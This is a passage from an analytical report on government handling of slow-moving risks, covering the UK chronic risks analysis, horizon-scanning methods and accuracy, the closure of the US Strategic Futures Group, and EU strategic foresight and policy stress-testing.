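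Officials defend the new targets by pointing out that the population is ageing and older people get more infections. They calculate that holding Gram-negative infections steady would leave them 17% below the level otherwise expected in 2029. They also argue that hospitals are more likely to support a target they can reach. The auditors reply that holding infections steady may not be progress towards the government's goal of bringing resistance under control by 2040.

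Farming did much better. Sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals, adjusted for the weight of livestock, fell from 62 milligrams per kilogram in 2014 to 26 in 2023. The departments credit voluntary cuts in preventive use and early support from the industry, which set up its own task force and set targets for different species. These may have been the easier reductions, since use stopped falling in 2023.

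### Whether being listed made a difference

There is little sign that the UK's separate assessment of chronic risks prompted government action on antimicrobial resistance. The government had been publishing strategies on resistance since 2000, and its current plan dates from May 2024, four months before officials completed the classified assessment. Later pressure came mostly from auditors and MPs. The UK Health Security Agency, which tracks resistant infections, described the audit and a parliamentary hearing as "high-level accountability and assurance exercises", and still reports on the recommendations that followed.

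One of those recommendations came from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. The committee asked for an assessment of the *level* of chronic risk that resistance presents. The government agreed, and pointed to the risk register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. But the register only lists resistance as a chronic risk, and the analysis describes it without giving a level.

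Listing the risk did not protect all the funding for work on it either. Funding for a programme that monitored resistant microbes in food, farming and the environment was due to end in March 2025, six months after the classified analysis, and the environment department told the auditors the work would not continue. The funding had always been temporary, but in August 2025 the government also said its budgets did not allow comprehensive monitoring of healthy animals across all major species, although some pilot projects were under way.

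The auditors also knew of no national exercise that had included antimicrobial resistance. They warned that it could quickly become an acute risk if, for example, every drug stopped working against tuberculosis or gonorrhoea. The Cabinet Office told them it was already satisfied with the government's focus on the subject. But when MPs asked about a sudden epidemic of resistant infections, health officials said it would be "more challenging" than the continuing threat, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *UK would struggle with emergency response to antimicrobial infection epidemic, MPs warn*.

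All this evidence comes from the first year or so after the classified analysis. Resistance also already had a plan, so listing may do more for a risk that no department has taken up. The lack of a named owner also matters most for such a risk, because there is no existing programme to fill the gap.

### The first year of the Resilience Action Plan

In the Resilience Action Plan, the government promised to publish the analysis of chronic risks, include guidance on using it, and develop further guidance for local risk assessments. It kept the first two promises on the day it published the plan. The Cabinet Office's implementation report of July 2026 covers local emergency planning in some detail but does not mention the third.

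That report mentions the analysis in only one of its 42 numbered paragraphs. There, the Cabinet Office says the analysis and the acute risk assessments together allow people to plan for both immediate crises and underlying trends, but it does not name a decision, budget or policy that changed because of the analysis. The best evidence of practical use is still the 2026 register guide's requirement to link chronic risks to acute ones.

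Elsewhere, the implementation report describes more concrete action on two of the listed threats. After a separate assessment of how the loss of ecosystems could affect national security, the government commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. In its strategy for critical minerals, the raw materials that key industries depend on, it aims to meet 10% of demand from domestic production and 20% from recycling, and to get no more than 60% of any one mineral from a single country. The Cabinet Office does not credit the *Chronic Risks Analysis* with either measure.

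## Horizon-scanning units: how they find, filter and pass on weak signals

Horizon-scanning units exist mainly to find threats that have not yet reached any list like the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers those that specialists already recognise. Their staff gather many possible signs of change, discard most of them, and pass the rest to people who can act.

The best-documented scan is academic. Every year since 2009, a group led by William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has chosen a short list of emerging issues that could affect biodiversity. The idea came from the sudden American and European enthusiasm for biofuels in 2006, when conservationists had not discussed how the policy might harm the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, suggest that conservationists might have foreseen this enthusiasm if they had been looking.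 The exercise is also cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000 at that time.

### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

Scanners first decide what they are looking for and where. Sutherland's group wants issues that are new or little known and could have a large effect within five to ten years. For *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025), Defra, the UK environment department, deliberately looked beyond its own remit.

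Next, the units collect candidate issues. For *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, drawn from their own research or from people they knew. These participants consulted about 700 people, but only a little over 10% came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, so signs noticed elsewhere were less likely to reach the panel.

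The participants submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six that fell outside the scan's scope and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, which left 88. They circulated the list in three orders so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same issues. Each participant then scored every issue from 1 to 1,000, alone and in confidence. The organisers converted the scores to ranks, which are easier to compare because one person may give scores of 900 freely while another rarely goes above 300.

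The organisers combine the ranks by taking the median rather than the mean, so that one person's extreme score can't move an issue far up or down the list. If five people rank an issue 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 80th, its mean rank is 20.4 but its median is 6. This keeps out eccentric suggestions, but it may also exclude a weak signal that only one person has understood. In 1986, a panel of Dutch experts would probably have outvoted the geographer who blamed the gas industry for the earthquake at Assen.

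Sutherland's group has a partial remedy. Before settling the shortlist, the organisers drop issues that more than 55% of participants have already heard of, but anyone can argue for keeping a well-known issue or reviving a low-ranked one. They retained one issue this way in the 2026 scan, which produced a shortlist of 35.

Each participant then investigated four or five shortlisted issues that others had submitted. In September 2025 they met for a workshop, where they debated the issues one at a time and scored each again after debating it. The published article included the 15 issues with the best median ranks.

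This is a modified form of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements privately, learn what the others think, and then judge again. Private scoring lets experts change their minds without publicly agreeing or disagreeing with a senior colleague. The scores are still opinions, though, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used a related method, acknowledges the criticism that Delphi can give unjustified confidence in subjective judgements.

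### Clustering, interpretation and briefing

The conservation scan mostly treats its issues one by one, but a government unit also has to look for connections between issues. This step, called clustering, is especially important for slow threats because their signs are scattered. In Groningen, one official might have had a report of a tremor and another a claim for a cracked wall, and neither would have seemed important on its own.

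The Government Office for Science often interprets what scanners have found by building scenarios with the departments concerned, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*. Policy teams can then test whether their current plans would still work in those scenarios. Because the departments help to write the warnings they receive, they may be more willing to use them.

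The last step is the briefing. Sutherland and Ockendon find that the most successful issues are specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague or general issues are harder to respond to, and many readers will already have heard of them. Slow threats tend to start out vague, so scanners may have to choose one consequence of a broad change and brief on that.

### What a preference for novelty leaves out

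At the start of the 2026 scan, the organisers excluded six issues about changes in funding for science, conservation and aid. Sutherland and colleagues explain that these changes were already happening and well known, so they did not qualify as horizon issues. That is reasonable for a scan meant to find new issues, but many creeping crises are also well known. Under these rules, a neglected threat becomes less likely to appear as more people hear of it, even if no one has responded to it.

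A government therefore also needs people who keep watching issues that earlier scans found. Scanners sometimes call this issue-centred scanning, as opposed to exploratory scanning for new issues. Issue-centred scanning is narrower and its results are less exciting, but only this kind of search would show a known threat getting worse.

Exploratory scans can still pick up a slow process when somebody measures it for the first time. One of the 15 issues for 2026 is the darkening of the oceans. Satellite data suggest that sunlight reached less deeply into 21% of the world's ocean in 2022 than in 2003, by 50 metres or more in some regions. Another issue is a worldwide decline in soil moisture since 2000. These are useful discoveries, but the changes had been under way for about two decades before they reached the list.

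### Why most warnings are wrong

Suppose a scanning unit collects 500 candidate signals in a year, 10 of which will eventually become serious. Its filter catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 490.

| | Becomes serious | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 441 | 443 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The unit flags 57 issues and is right about eight of them, or 14%. The filter is fairly good, but most of its flags are wrong because serious issues are rare. Even a small error rate among the many harmless candidates produces far more false flags than correct ones.

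If a unit sent a minister 57 warnings in random order, about one a week, and eight of them concerned serious issues, the first five would have a 46% chance of all coming to nothing. If the serious threats developed slowly and only two became visible before the next election, the minister would have seen two successes in 57 warnings. Many people would stop reading the warnings by then, even though the unit had performed as designed.

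The unit could require stronger evidence before sending a warning. If it then wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless issues but caught only half of the serious ones, it would send about 15 warnings, and about a third of them would be correct. The minister would trust the unit more, but it would miss five serious issues instead of two.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another team reviewed the 57 flags with the same accuracy as the first filter, and made its errors independently, about 11 would remain and more than half of those would be right. Between three and four of the original ten threats would still be missed. The second round of a Delphi exercise attempts something similar, but the same people score both times, so they will repeat many of their mistakes.

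The action a unit recommends also matters. On a simple expected-value calculation, acting on one of the 57 flags is worthwhile if the action costs less than 14% of the loss it would prevent. A few weeks of further research would usually cost less than that, but closing a gas field because of one flag might not. Units that present every finding as a call for action will probably lose their readers' attention sooner than those that suggest a small next step.

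### More candidates from automated scanning

Software can search news, research papers, patents and social media continuously and on a scale no panel could match. Australia has used such a system to watch for animal and plant diseases since 2006. It picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further searches found that other closed farms were selling equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

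In that case people knew roughly what to look for. Keyword searches work much less well for a change that doesn't yet have a name, and they miss anything unpublished or behind a paywall. Language models have eased the first problem because they can search by meaning, process text in many languages and group similar findings. In Britain, the Government Office for Science is developing GOSInsights, a web application that will give civil servants access to its data and analysis on emerging technologies.

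AI has also begun to supply candidate issues. While preparing for the 2026 workshop, Sutherland's group discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submitted issues. The organisers scrutinised both more closely, and neither reached the final 15. Two issues are too few to judge the quality of AI's suggestions, but the source of a suggestion matters to a panel that relies on its members' own networks, because members who ask similar models may submit the same widely discussed ideas.

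Easier collection can make false alarms much more common. Suppose that software raises the number of candidates from 500 to 5,000, and the number of serious ones from 10 to 15. The same filter would now catch 12 serious issues, four more than before, but it would produce about 511 flags, of which only 2.3% would be serious. To get that share back to 14%, the unit would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.5%. AI may well help with that too, but a unit that uses it only to search will mostly give the people who filter more to read.

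Cuhls reported that some practitioners already feared decision-makers would trust automated scanning so much that they would see no further need for larger foresight exercises. It is also hard to tell how much AI has improved the results. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a 2026 paper on health technologies, notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise what they find. Without such guidance, AI-assisted scans are hard to compare with manual ones.

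### How accurate scans have been

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed what had become of the 15 topics from the first conservation scan.

| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread importance and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. The reviewers wrote a short assessment of each topic, counted how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored its change in importance with another Delphi-style procedure. They also surveyed conservation organisations. In 2010 about three-quarters of those surveyed had not heard of microplastics as an issue, so the scan was ahead of most of its audience on that topic.

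Eleven successes out of 15 is a good result, but the test was generous. The reviewers included people who had organised the scan, and a topic could count as a success by attracting papers and news coverage, even if it had little effect on wildlife. The review also doesn't show how many important issues the scan missed or what became of the candidates it rejected, so the scan could have overlooked most of what matters despite the high success rate of its final list.

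Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence, across ten years of scans, that participants' expertise determined which topics they chose. This should reassure people who worry that panel members only promote their own fields. They also found that the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for nine of the 15 topics and fallen for six, so early notice of an issue evidently doesn't guarantee that anybody will keep working on it.

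Researchers have measured accuracy more strictly in health care, where scanners try to predict which new drugs and devices will matter. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, treated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre like a diagnostic test. They compared its predictions with expert opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later:

- It had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved important.
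- It had correctly passed over 73% of those that did not.
- Of the technologies it flagged, 14% proved important.
- Of those it passed over, 98% proved unimportant.

The third figure happens to match the one in the invented example above. The fourth is less impressive than it sounds. The results imply that only about 6% of all the technologies became important, so a system that flagged nothing would have been right 94% of the time. The first figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 36% to 92%, because so few technologies became important. Simpson and colleagues still considered the accuracy acceptable.

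Sweden's early-warning system for medicines has a similar record. Between 2010 and 2015 it produced early reports on 71 of 253 new medicines. These included 16 of the 21 that later had large sales, but the other 55 did not sell on that scale. Its scanners chose some medicines for other reasons, such as safety or an innovative way of treating a disease, so not all of those 55 were mistakes.

Longer-term forecasts can also be accurate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review of a long-term Delphi study of health care that proved accurate on 14 of 18 issues. Experts had already selected these issues, as with the conservation topics, and there is no count of those they left out.

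All these studies have difficulty assessing warnings that help prevent the threat. Simpson and colleagues point out that an early-warning system may reduce a technology's impact, because it is partly meant to help control the technology's spread. A possible example comes from the conservation scan, whose panel warned in 2016 that melting sea ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 now bans such fishing for at least 16 years. If the ban holds, the threat will not materialise, and a simple count of threats that did would record the warning as a false alarm. The organisers say it is impossible to determine whether the scan made any difference.

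### A scanner with a reader waiting

Health care also has the clearest example of a scanning unit whose findings another organisation has to consider. The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University looks for new medicines on behalf of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments. Until late 2021, the Observatory sent NICE a briefing 17 to 20 months before it expected a medicine to be approved or launched. NICE then decided whether to appraise the medicine. If NICE recommends a medicine, the health service normally has to fund it within three months.

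Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, followed 693 topics that the Observatory submitted to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them. By November 2021 it had published guidance on 70, while 137 had been suspended or terminated, most often because the company had withdrawn its application or decided not to submit evidence. NICE had sent another 27 back for further monitoring, usually because the Observatory had submitted them too early.

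The 94% shows that the reader took up the findings, which few other scanning units can demonstrate. But new medicines are unusually easy to follow, because each has a company behind it, registered trials and an expected approval date, and NICE has a standard procedure for dealing with it. Few slow threats have any of these.

### Where the British units have sat

The Horizon Scanning Centre, part of the Government Office for Science, identified eight groups of potentially disruptive technologies for the Treasury's guidance on the 2007 spending review, according to the UK Government. All departments were to take these technologies into account, and they had good reason to read the guidance because they were seeking money from the Treasury.

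The Cabinet Office also had a smaller, security-oriented team, which the government scrapped in 2010. The cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood, later asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review horizon scanning across government. By 2013 the government had rebuilt the capability, as Ross (2013) noted with some amusement in *Civil servants have built a telescope*.

Day found that departments' horizon scanning was poorly connected to policy and to other departments' scanning, especially at senior levels. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) reports that Day thought ministers and officials were "too focussed on tactical issues" and hard to interest in something that might be 50 years away. The review recommended that Heywood personally take charge of horizon scanning, and the government accepted all its recommendations.

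Heywood set up a steering group with the heads of several major departments, which met every quarter and could brief the cabinet and the National Security Council. Day chaired a second group of working-level scanners, which met monthly. Both groups could commission studies from departments, and the first studies covered demographic change and technologies that mattered to defence and security. The new structure had no research team of its own.

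This brought the findings to more senior people but did not require ministers to respond. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the parliamentary committee that had called for the review, questioned why the structure should answer to the cabinet secretary rather than the whole cabinet. Another committee of MPs was harsher the following year, finding "substantial weaknesses", particularly a lack of transparency and of views from outside government. It blamed poor planning and unclear ministerial oversight (UK Parliament, *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views*, 2014).

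The MPs also thought the government had neglected the horizon scanners it already had. In a statement published by Wired-Gov, Andrew Miller, chair of the Science and Technology Committee, called the Foresight Unit in the Government Office for Science outstanding but said it played only a marginal role in the new programme. The committee largely blamed the unit's limited influence on its location in the business department, away from the centre of government. One witness had told the committee that a small team in the Cabinet Office worked alongside a much larger group at the science office.

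The government had already begun to address this. In March 2014, two months before the MPs reported, it formed a joint team from both offices, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme Team* (2014). By 2016, every department did some scanning and the cabinet secretary still had ultimate responsibility for it, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016).

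Some departments used the results regularly. HM Government told Parliament in 2013 that scanning formed the basis of quarterly discussions among Treasury directors and had helped the department decide to strengthen its teams on financial services and the euro area. This is the government's own account, given to a committee investigating its performance, but the arrangement is sensible because the findings go to people who meet on fixed dates and control staffing.

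### Singapore and Canada

Singapore has put its units closer to the centre of government. The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, started in 2004, is part of the national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office. Its analysts use software to find themes in large amounts of text and to sort passages by whether their tone is positive, negative or neutral (sentiment analysis). The Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, explores longer-term questions and is now part of the same office's Strategy Group, which also coordinates policy across ministries.

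Policy Horizons Canada has worked within the federal department for employment and social development, with a steering committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants in their departments. In 2024 it ranked 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact. The top-ranked disruption was a world in which people cannot tell what is true, a gradual change of a kind that is hard to score in a risk register. The unit's host department has no authority over most of the others that would have to respond, so the unit's influence depends largely on whether the deputy ministers take the findings back to their own departments.

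Singapore has had the same governing party since 1959, which gives its officials more reason to plan for distant events wherever they work in government. Its example is therefore limited evidence that a unit should sit as close to the head of government as possible. The Government Office for Science (2021) found "no silver bullet" for effective foresight, and advised governments to consider the whole political and social setting as well as the unit.

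### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

The American unit, the Strategic Futures Group, shows the danger of being close to power. It belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the most senior US officials. The group's main product was *Global Trends*, a public report every four years on the long-term future.

On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), which oversees the council, announced a reorganisation that would cut its size by more than 40%. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group on the grounds that it had neglected its purpose and pushed a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that it violated professional standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities.

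Former officials, however, told The New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. ODNI did not specify which standards the draft had broken, so outsiders cannot check the charge from its announcement. The announcement does suggest that cost was not the main reason, since ODNI estimated the savings from changes to four other bodies but gave no figure for this one.

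A long-range forecast will often conflict with a government's current priorities, because those priorities may be contributing to the threat. If that conflict is a reason to reject a report, a unit inside government will find it hardest to warn about threats that its own government helps cause. The same reorganisation also directed ODNI's research agency to invest in near-term problems rather than long-term concepts.

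Sutherland's scan, by contrast, has survived for 17 years on small grants from charities and research bodies. Ministers cannot close it, but they are not obliged to read it. The British government took about three years to replace the team it scrapped in 2010. A gap that long does more harm with slow threats than with sudden ones, because the evidence for a slow threat is often a small change from one year to the next, and someone has to be there to compare the years.

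## Strategic foresight in the European Union

The European Union has spread its foresight work over several institutions, so no single politician could end it as quickly as Gabbard ended the Strategic Futures Group. But warnings also have to pass through more institutions to reach the people who can act on them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and pass. To influence a law, a finding about a slow threat usually has to reach the officials drafting the proposal before they have decided its purpose.

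### From a shared scan to a draft law

Much of the scanning takes place in the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), which the EU institutions run together. Its members carry out a joint horizon scan, hold an annual conference and publish a report on global trends every five years, before each new political cycle. The 2024 edition, *Choosing Europe's future*, looks ahead to 2040.

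The Commission uses this material in its own Strategic Foresight Reports, which it began publishing in 2020. For the European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), it also consulted think tanks, a foresight network of EU agencies, and the EU-wide Foresight Network, which connects ministers and senior officials from the member states. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provides much of the expertise. Its staff develop scenarios, train officials from other departments and carry out foresight studies for them.

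The reports have no legal force, so policymakers are free to ignore their findings. But when the first one came out, the European Commission promised in its *Questions and Answers* on the report that later editions would inform the president's annual State of the Union address and the Commission's work programme, which lists the proposals planned for the coming year.

Impact assessments give foresight a more direct route into lawmaking. Before proposing a major law, Commission officials usually compare several options with a baseline in which the EU does nothing new. In 2021 the Commission added foresight to its guidance on these assessments as "Tool #20". *Strategic Foresight and Policy Evaluation* (De Vito and Taffoni, 2023) describes the tool's two main steps. Officials should first use megatrends, large and long-running changes such as the ageing of the population, to define the problem.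 They should then use scenarios to judge how each option would perform in different futures. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which independently checks the quality of draft assessments, has had to consider foresight since January 2020.

This arrangement makes sense for slow threats. If officials define a problem only by present conditions, they may choose an option that works for five years but fails in twenty, and later steps in the process are unlikely to correct the mistake.

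### Critical raw materials, from list to law

Critical raw materials, such as the lithium in batteries, show how hard it is to establish that foresight led to a law. The EU listed 14 of them in 2011, nine years before the first Strategic Foresight Report, and 34 by 2023. Officials therefore knew about the problem before the reports began, although foresight may have helped them see how serious it could become.

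In September 2020 the Commission published a plan for securing these materials and, a few days later, its first foresight report. According to EU Reporter, the Commission presented the plan as "a first example" of foresight in use. This is only an assertion, since it does not identify any measure that foresight changed.

The theme of the 2021 report was "open strategic autonomy", the EU's ability to act independently while remaining open to trade. In March 2023 the Commission proposed the Critical Raw Materials Act, with targets for mining, processing and recycling in Europe. By then the pandemic had disrupted supply chains and Russia had cut gas deliveries, so governments had good reason to worry about dependence even without the foresight reports.

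The academic article *Strategic foresight as a beacon for the new EU industrial policy* (2024) makes the best case that the reports influenced policy. It credits them, and the consultations around them, with helping to bring "resilience" and "open strategic autonomy" into the EU's industrial strategy. That would matter because officials can more easily put a problem on an agenda when they have a word for it. But the reports' influence is difficult to separate from that of the shortages at the time.

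The link between the shared scan and the reports is much better documented. In the 2025 report, the Commission credits four boxes on emerging issues to the ESPAS scan. One box describes states and companies forming alliances to dominate particular resources, as the OPEC countries have done with oil. But this signal appeared two years after the Commission proposed the law. The report's recommendations, such as more domestic extraction, recycling and research on substitutes, mostly continue existing policy.

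The 2025 report also called for a framework on fairness between generations. Within six months, in March 2026, the Commission adopted a strategy on the subject, together with a European Commission staff working document (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had appointed a commissioner for intergenerational fairness in 2024, so the report probably endorsed work that was already planned.

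### "Resilience 2.0" and the missing 2026 report

The Commission published no foresight report in 2024, when its term was ending. A vice-president had led its foresight work since 2019, but von der Leyen did not explicitly mention foresight when she presented the structure of her second Commission. The European Policy Centre's *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come* (2024) called for a new directorate "at the top of the Commission's pyramid" to take on the work.

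The next report, "Resilience 2.0", came out on 9 September 2025, the day before the State of the Union address. In 2020 the Commission had already used "resilience" to mean changing and emerging stronger from a crisis, as well as recovering from it. The "2.0" adds anticipation, so that the EU prepares for several possible futures instead of treating each crisis as a turning point.

The Commission describes long-term trends, sets out what a resilient EU should look like in 2040 and proposes action in eight areas: the EU's role in the world, security, technology, the economy, well-being, education, democracy and demographic change. Its recommendations include a single market for savings and investments and an assessment of the risks of misuse, malfunction or misalignment in the most advanced AI models.

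Many of the trends are slow and would fit poorly on a risk matrix. The Commission expects the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023, a projection from the ESPAS trends report. It also describes how democracies erode gradually and how hard they are to restore.

Some of the evidence, such as losses from extreme weather, could provide useful indicators. Extreme weather cost the EU €738 billion between 1980 and 2023, with 22% of those losses in the last three years. Annual losses averaged about €54 billion from 2021 to 2023, compared with €14 billion before that. Three years are too few to establish a trend, because one disastrous flood can distort the average, but officials could keep tracking the figure. The Commission does not propose a level of losses that would require a policy review.

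The Commission calls the report "transitional" because the report did not use the full range of foresight methods. It discusses trends and recommends actions, but does not present alternative futures in which those actions might fail. The Commission promised that from 2026 a "robust foresight process", including work on alternative scenarios, would inform the annual reports, and that officials would use foresight throughout policymaking.

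According to EUbusiness, the Commission had already used scenarios for its 2023 report, in the form of several versions of a sustainable Europe in 2050. It had also used backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working out the steps that would lead to it. The promise for 2026 was therefore partly a return to an earlier practice.

The 2026 report was to examine the EU's long-term role in the world. The Commission announced it in December 2025 and accepted comments until 22 January 2026. *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, an entry on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, lists the report as "in preparation", and the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. With no public findings yet, nobody outside the institutions can tell whether the new process is any better.

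The delay also weakens one of the links promised in 2020. The European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) on 4 November, apparently before the foresight report that was supposed to inform it. Officials may have used unpublished drafts of the report, but outsiders cannot trace any influence those drafts had.

### How to stress-test a law

Policy analysts can stress-test a law, much as engineers stress-test a product, by imagining a disruptive future and checking whether the law would still achieve its purpose. Fernandes and Heflich (2022), in *How to stress-test EU policies*, developed a method for this at the European Parliament's research service. They consider, for example, whether EU rules on legal migration would still work if the internet failed. The testers then ask which provisions would help the rules survive and what lawmakers could add.

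The method comes from research they commissioned from Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues (2021), in *Stress-testing EU policies*. It has three parts:

- Read the law for provisions that make it flexible.
- Look back at how it performed during a real shock, in this case Covid-19.
- Choose a few unlikely but damaging events, develop them into scenarios, and work out how the law would cope with each.

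Andersen and colleagues recommend mixed groups for working out the consequences, because a specialist in one field may overlook effects in another. They used futures wheels, the same kind of diagram that the UK government recommends for its chronic risks. Their pilot covered three policy areas:

| Law tested | Imagined disruptions |
|---|---|
| The proposed AI Act | A large cyber attack; widespread flooding in Europe and the rest of the world |
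| Three directives on informing and consulting workers | Prolonged drought and wildfires around the Mediterranean; a global economic crisis |
| Rules on state aid to companies | A new pro-war US president; a surge in the black economy |

Andersen and colleagues chose the flooding scenario to test a law on AI because flooding lies outside the law's own field. They had found no earlier case of anyone testing a policy this way, although Covid-19 had just shown how far the effects of a health crisis can spread.

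The pilot study concluded that a few well-chosen scenarios can reveal weaknesses in legislation without much data or statistical modelling. It suggested a light test for every new proposal and a more thorough one when a law comes up for review. It also warned that a test may achieve little if it happens only at the end of drafting, and that officials need to repeat it as conditions change. The pilot showed that the method was workable, but it could not show that tested laws perform better, which would require following them through a later crisis.

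The choice of events matters a great deal for creeping crises. Most events in the pilot are sudden, and a law that withstands every sudden shock on a list can still fail as conditions slowly deteriorate. The following invented figures show the cost, in billions of euros, of three ways to secure a metal that European factories import.

| Option | Trade stays open | Six-month export ban | Supply shrinks over 15 years |
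|---|---|---|---|
| Keep importing | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Build a stockpile | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Build recycling plants | 4 | 7 | 6 |

If officials tested only the first two futures and wanted to limit the worst outcome, they would choose the stockpile, which costs at most €3 billion in either. If they also tested the slow decline, they would choose recycling, because the stockpile would eventually run out and its worst cost would rise to €14 billion, while recycling would never cost more than €7 billion. The same method leads to the better choice only if someone thinks to include the slow decline.

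The Joint Research Centre's *Stress-testing of policy options using foresight scenarios* (2024) describes a pilot that stress-tested a real proposal on standard essential patents. These patents cover technology that a manufacturer must use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G. Participants tested five policy options and the baseline against scenarios of the EU's global standing in 2040. This helped them see which options were more robust and how to improve them.

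The pilot took place early in the impact assessment, when the options were still open, but "was not an official part of it". The officials responsible for the proposal could therefore learn from the results without having to explain what they had done with them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the patent proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the pilot will probably never provide evidence of how a stress-tested law performs.

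EIPA, an institute that trains European public officials, teaches a version of stress-testing that takes only two three-hour workshops and ends with an action plan. The Parliament's researchers continued their own stress-testing with EU rail transport policy, and the European Parliament (2023) concluded that such tests could give Parliament more influence in setting the agenda and making laws. This was a recommendation for what Parliament might do, not an example of a law it had changed.

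### How often proposals use foresight

The fullest count comes from Anghel (2024), also of the Parliament's research service, who examined how the Commission used foresight in impact assessments between January 2020 and December 2023. The number of assessments using some foresight grew over the period, but methods and quality varied greatly between departments. Nine of the 63 assessments drew on a dedicated foresight study, and the Joint Research Centre carried out most of those studies.

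Even a dedicated foresight study may not affect the choice between options. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has asked officials to use foresight consistently throughout an assessment, including when they define the problem and develop the options. Tool #20 already recommends this, so the Board's comments suggest that officials sometimes add foresight to an assessment without letting it influence the main argument.

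De Vito and Taffoni similarly describe the use of foresight in policymaking as "piecemeal" and mostly limited to the early stages. They want evaluators to use it too when they review existing laws. This could be especially valuable for slow threats, because evaluators return to a law after several years, when they can check whether its assumptions still hold and compare the trend with what its drafters expected.

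De Vito and Taffoni compare the EU with Wales, where the obligation is stronger. A Welsh law of 2015 requires 48 public bodies to consider the long term and to show in their impact assessments how they do so. The Commission has only guidance and a review board. De Vito and Taffoni do not measure whether the Welsh duty improves decisions, but it makes it harder for an office to leave out the long term unnoticed.

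On 28 April 2026 the European Commission published a new policy on how it prepares laws. Verfassungsblog (2026) contrasts it with the 2021 policy, which sought to make foresight part of the whole process. The Commission now wants "simplicity by design" and will gradually revise its guidelines and toolbox. It has also promised impact assessments for more initiatives, which would create more opportunities to use foresight. But Anghel points out that foresight studies need time and resources, and departments that have to write more assessments may have less of both.

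### The Committee's criticism and the Commission's reply

The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil-society organisations, welcomed the Commission's "Resilience 2.0" report but found it "too close to existing political trajectories". It thought the Commission had mostly argued for its current priorities when it should have tested them. The Committee adopted this opinion in March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions.

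The Committee asked for at least three alternative futures, including an optimistic, a pessimistic and a highly disruptive one. It also wanted the Commission to document how it had challenged its assumptions, analysed the interactions between trends and tested its recommendations. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether a recommendation survived serious testing or was simply already on the Commission's agenda.

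Philip von Brockdorff, the economist who drafted the opinion, gave an example of a suitable test when Mazzantini (2026) interviewed him for *Beyond unforeseeable crises*. He would ask what would happen if Europe lost its technological leadership for good, and whether it was ready to depend more on services. A government trying to regain that leadership may find these questions awkward, but a foresight team should be able to ask them.

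The Committee also complained that the Commission relied too heavily on "linear megatrends". This complaint is less convincing for slow threats, because ageing, biodiversity loss and the erosion of democracy are long-running trends, and a report that neglected them in favour of dramatic surprises would miss most creeping crises. The Committee is right, though, that trends do not always continue at the same pace. The Commission mentions climate tipping points but does not develop a scenario in which Europe passes one.

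The Committee also wanted the EU to examine its own weaknesses, for example by testing whether its administration could cope with AI in regulatory work and a larger membership by 2030. Other requests, such as more attention to small businesses and a permanent role for the Committee in supplying weak signals, reflect its members' interests more directly. The Committee called itself "uniquely placed" to detect these signals but offered no record of signals it had found early.

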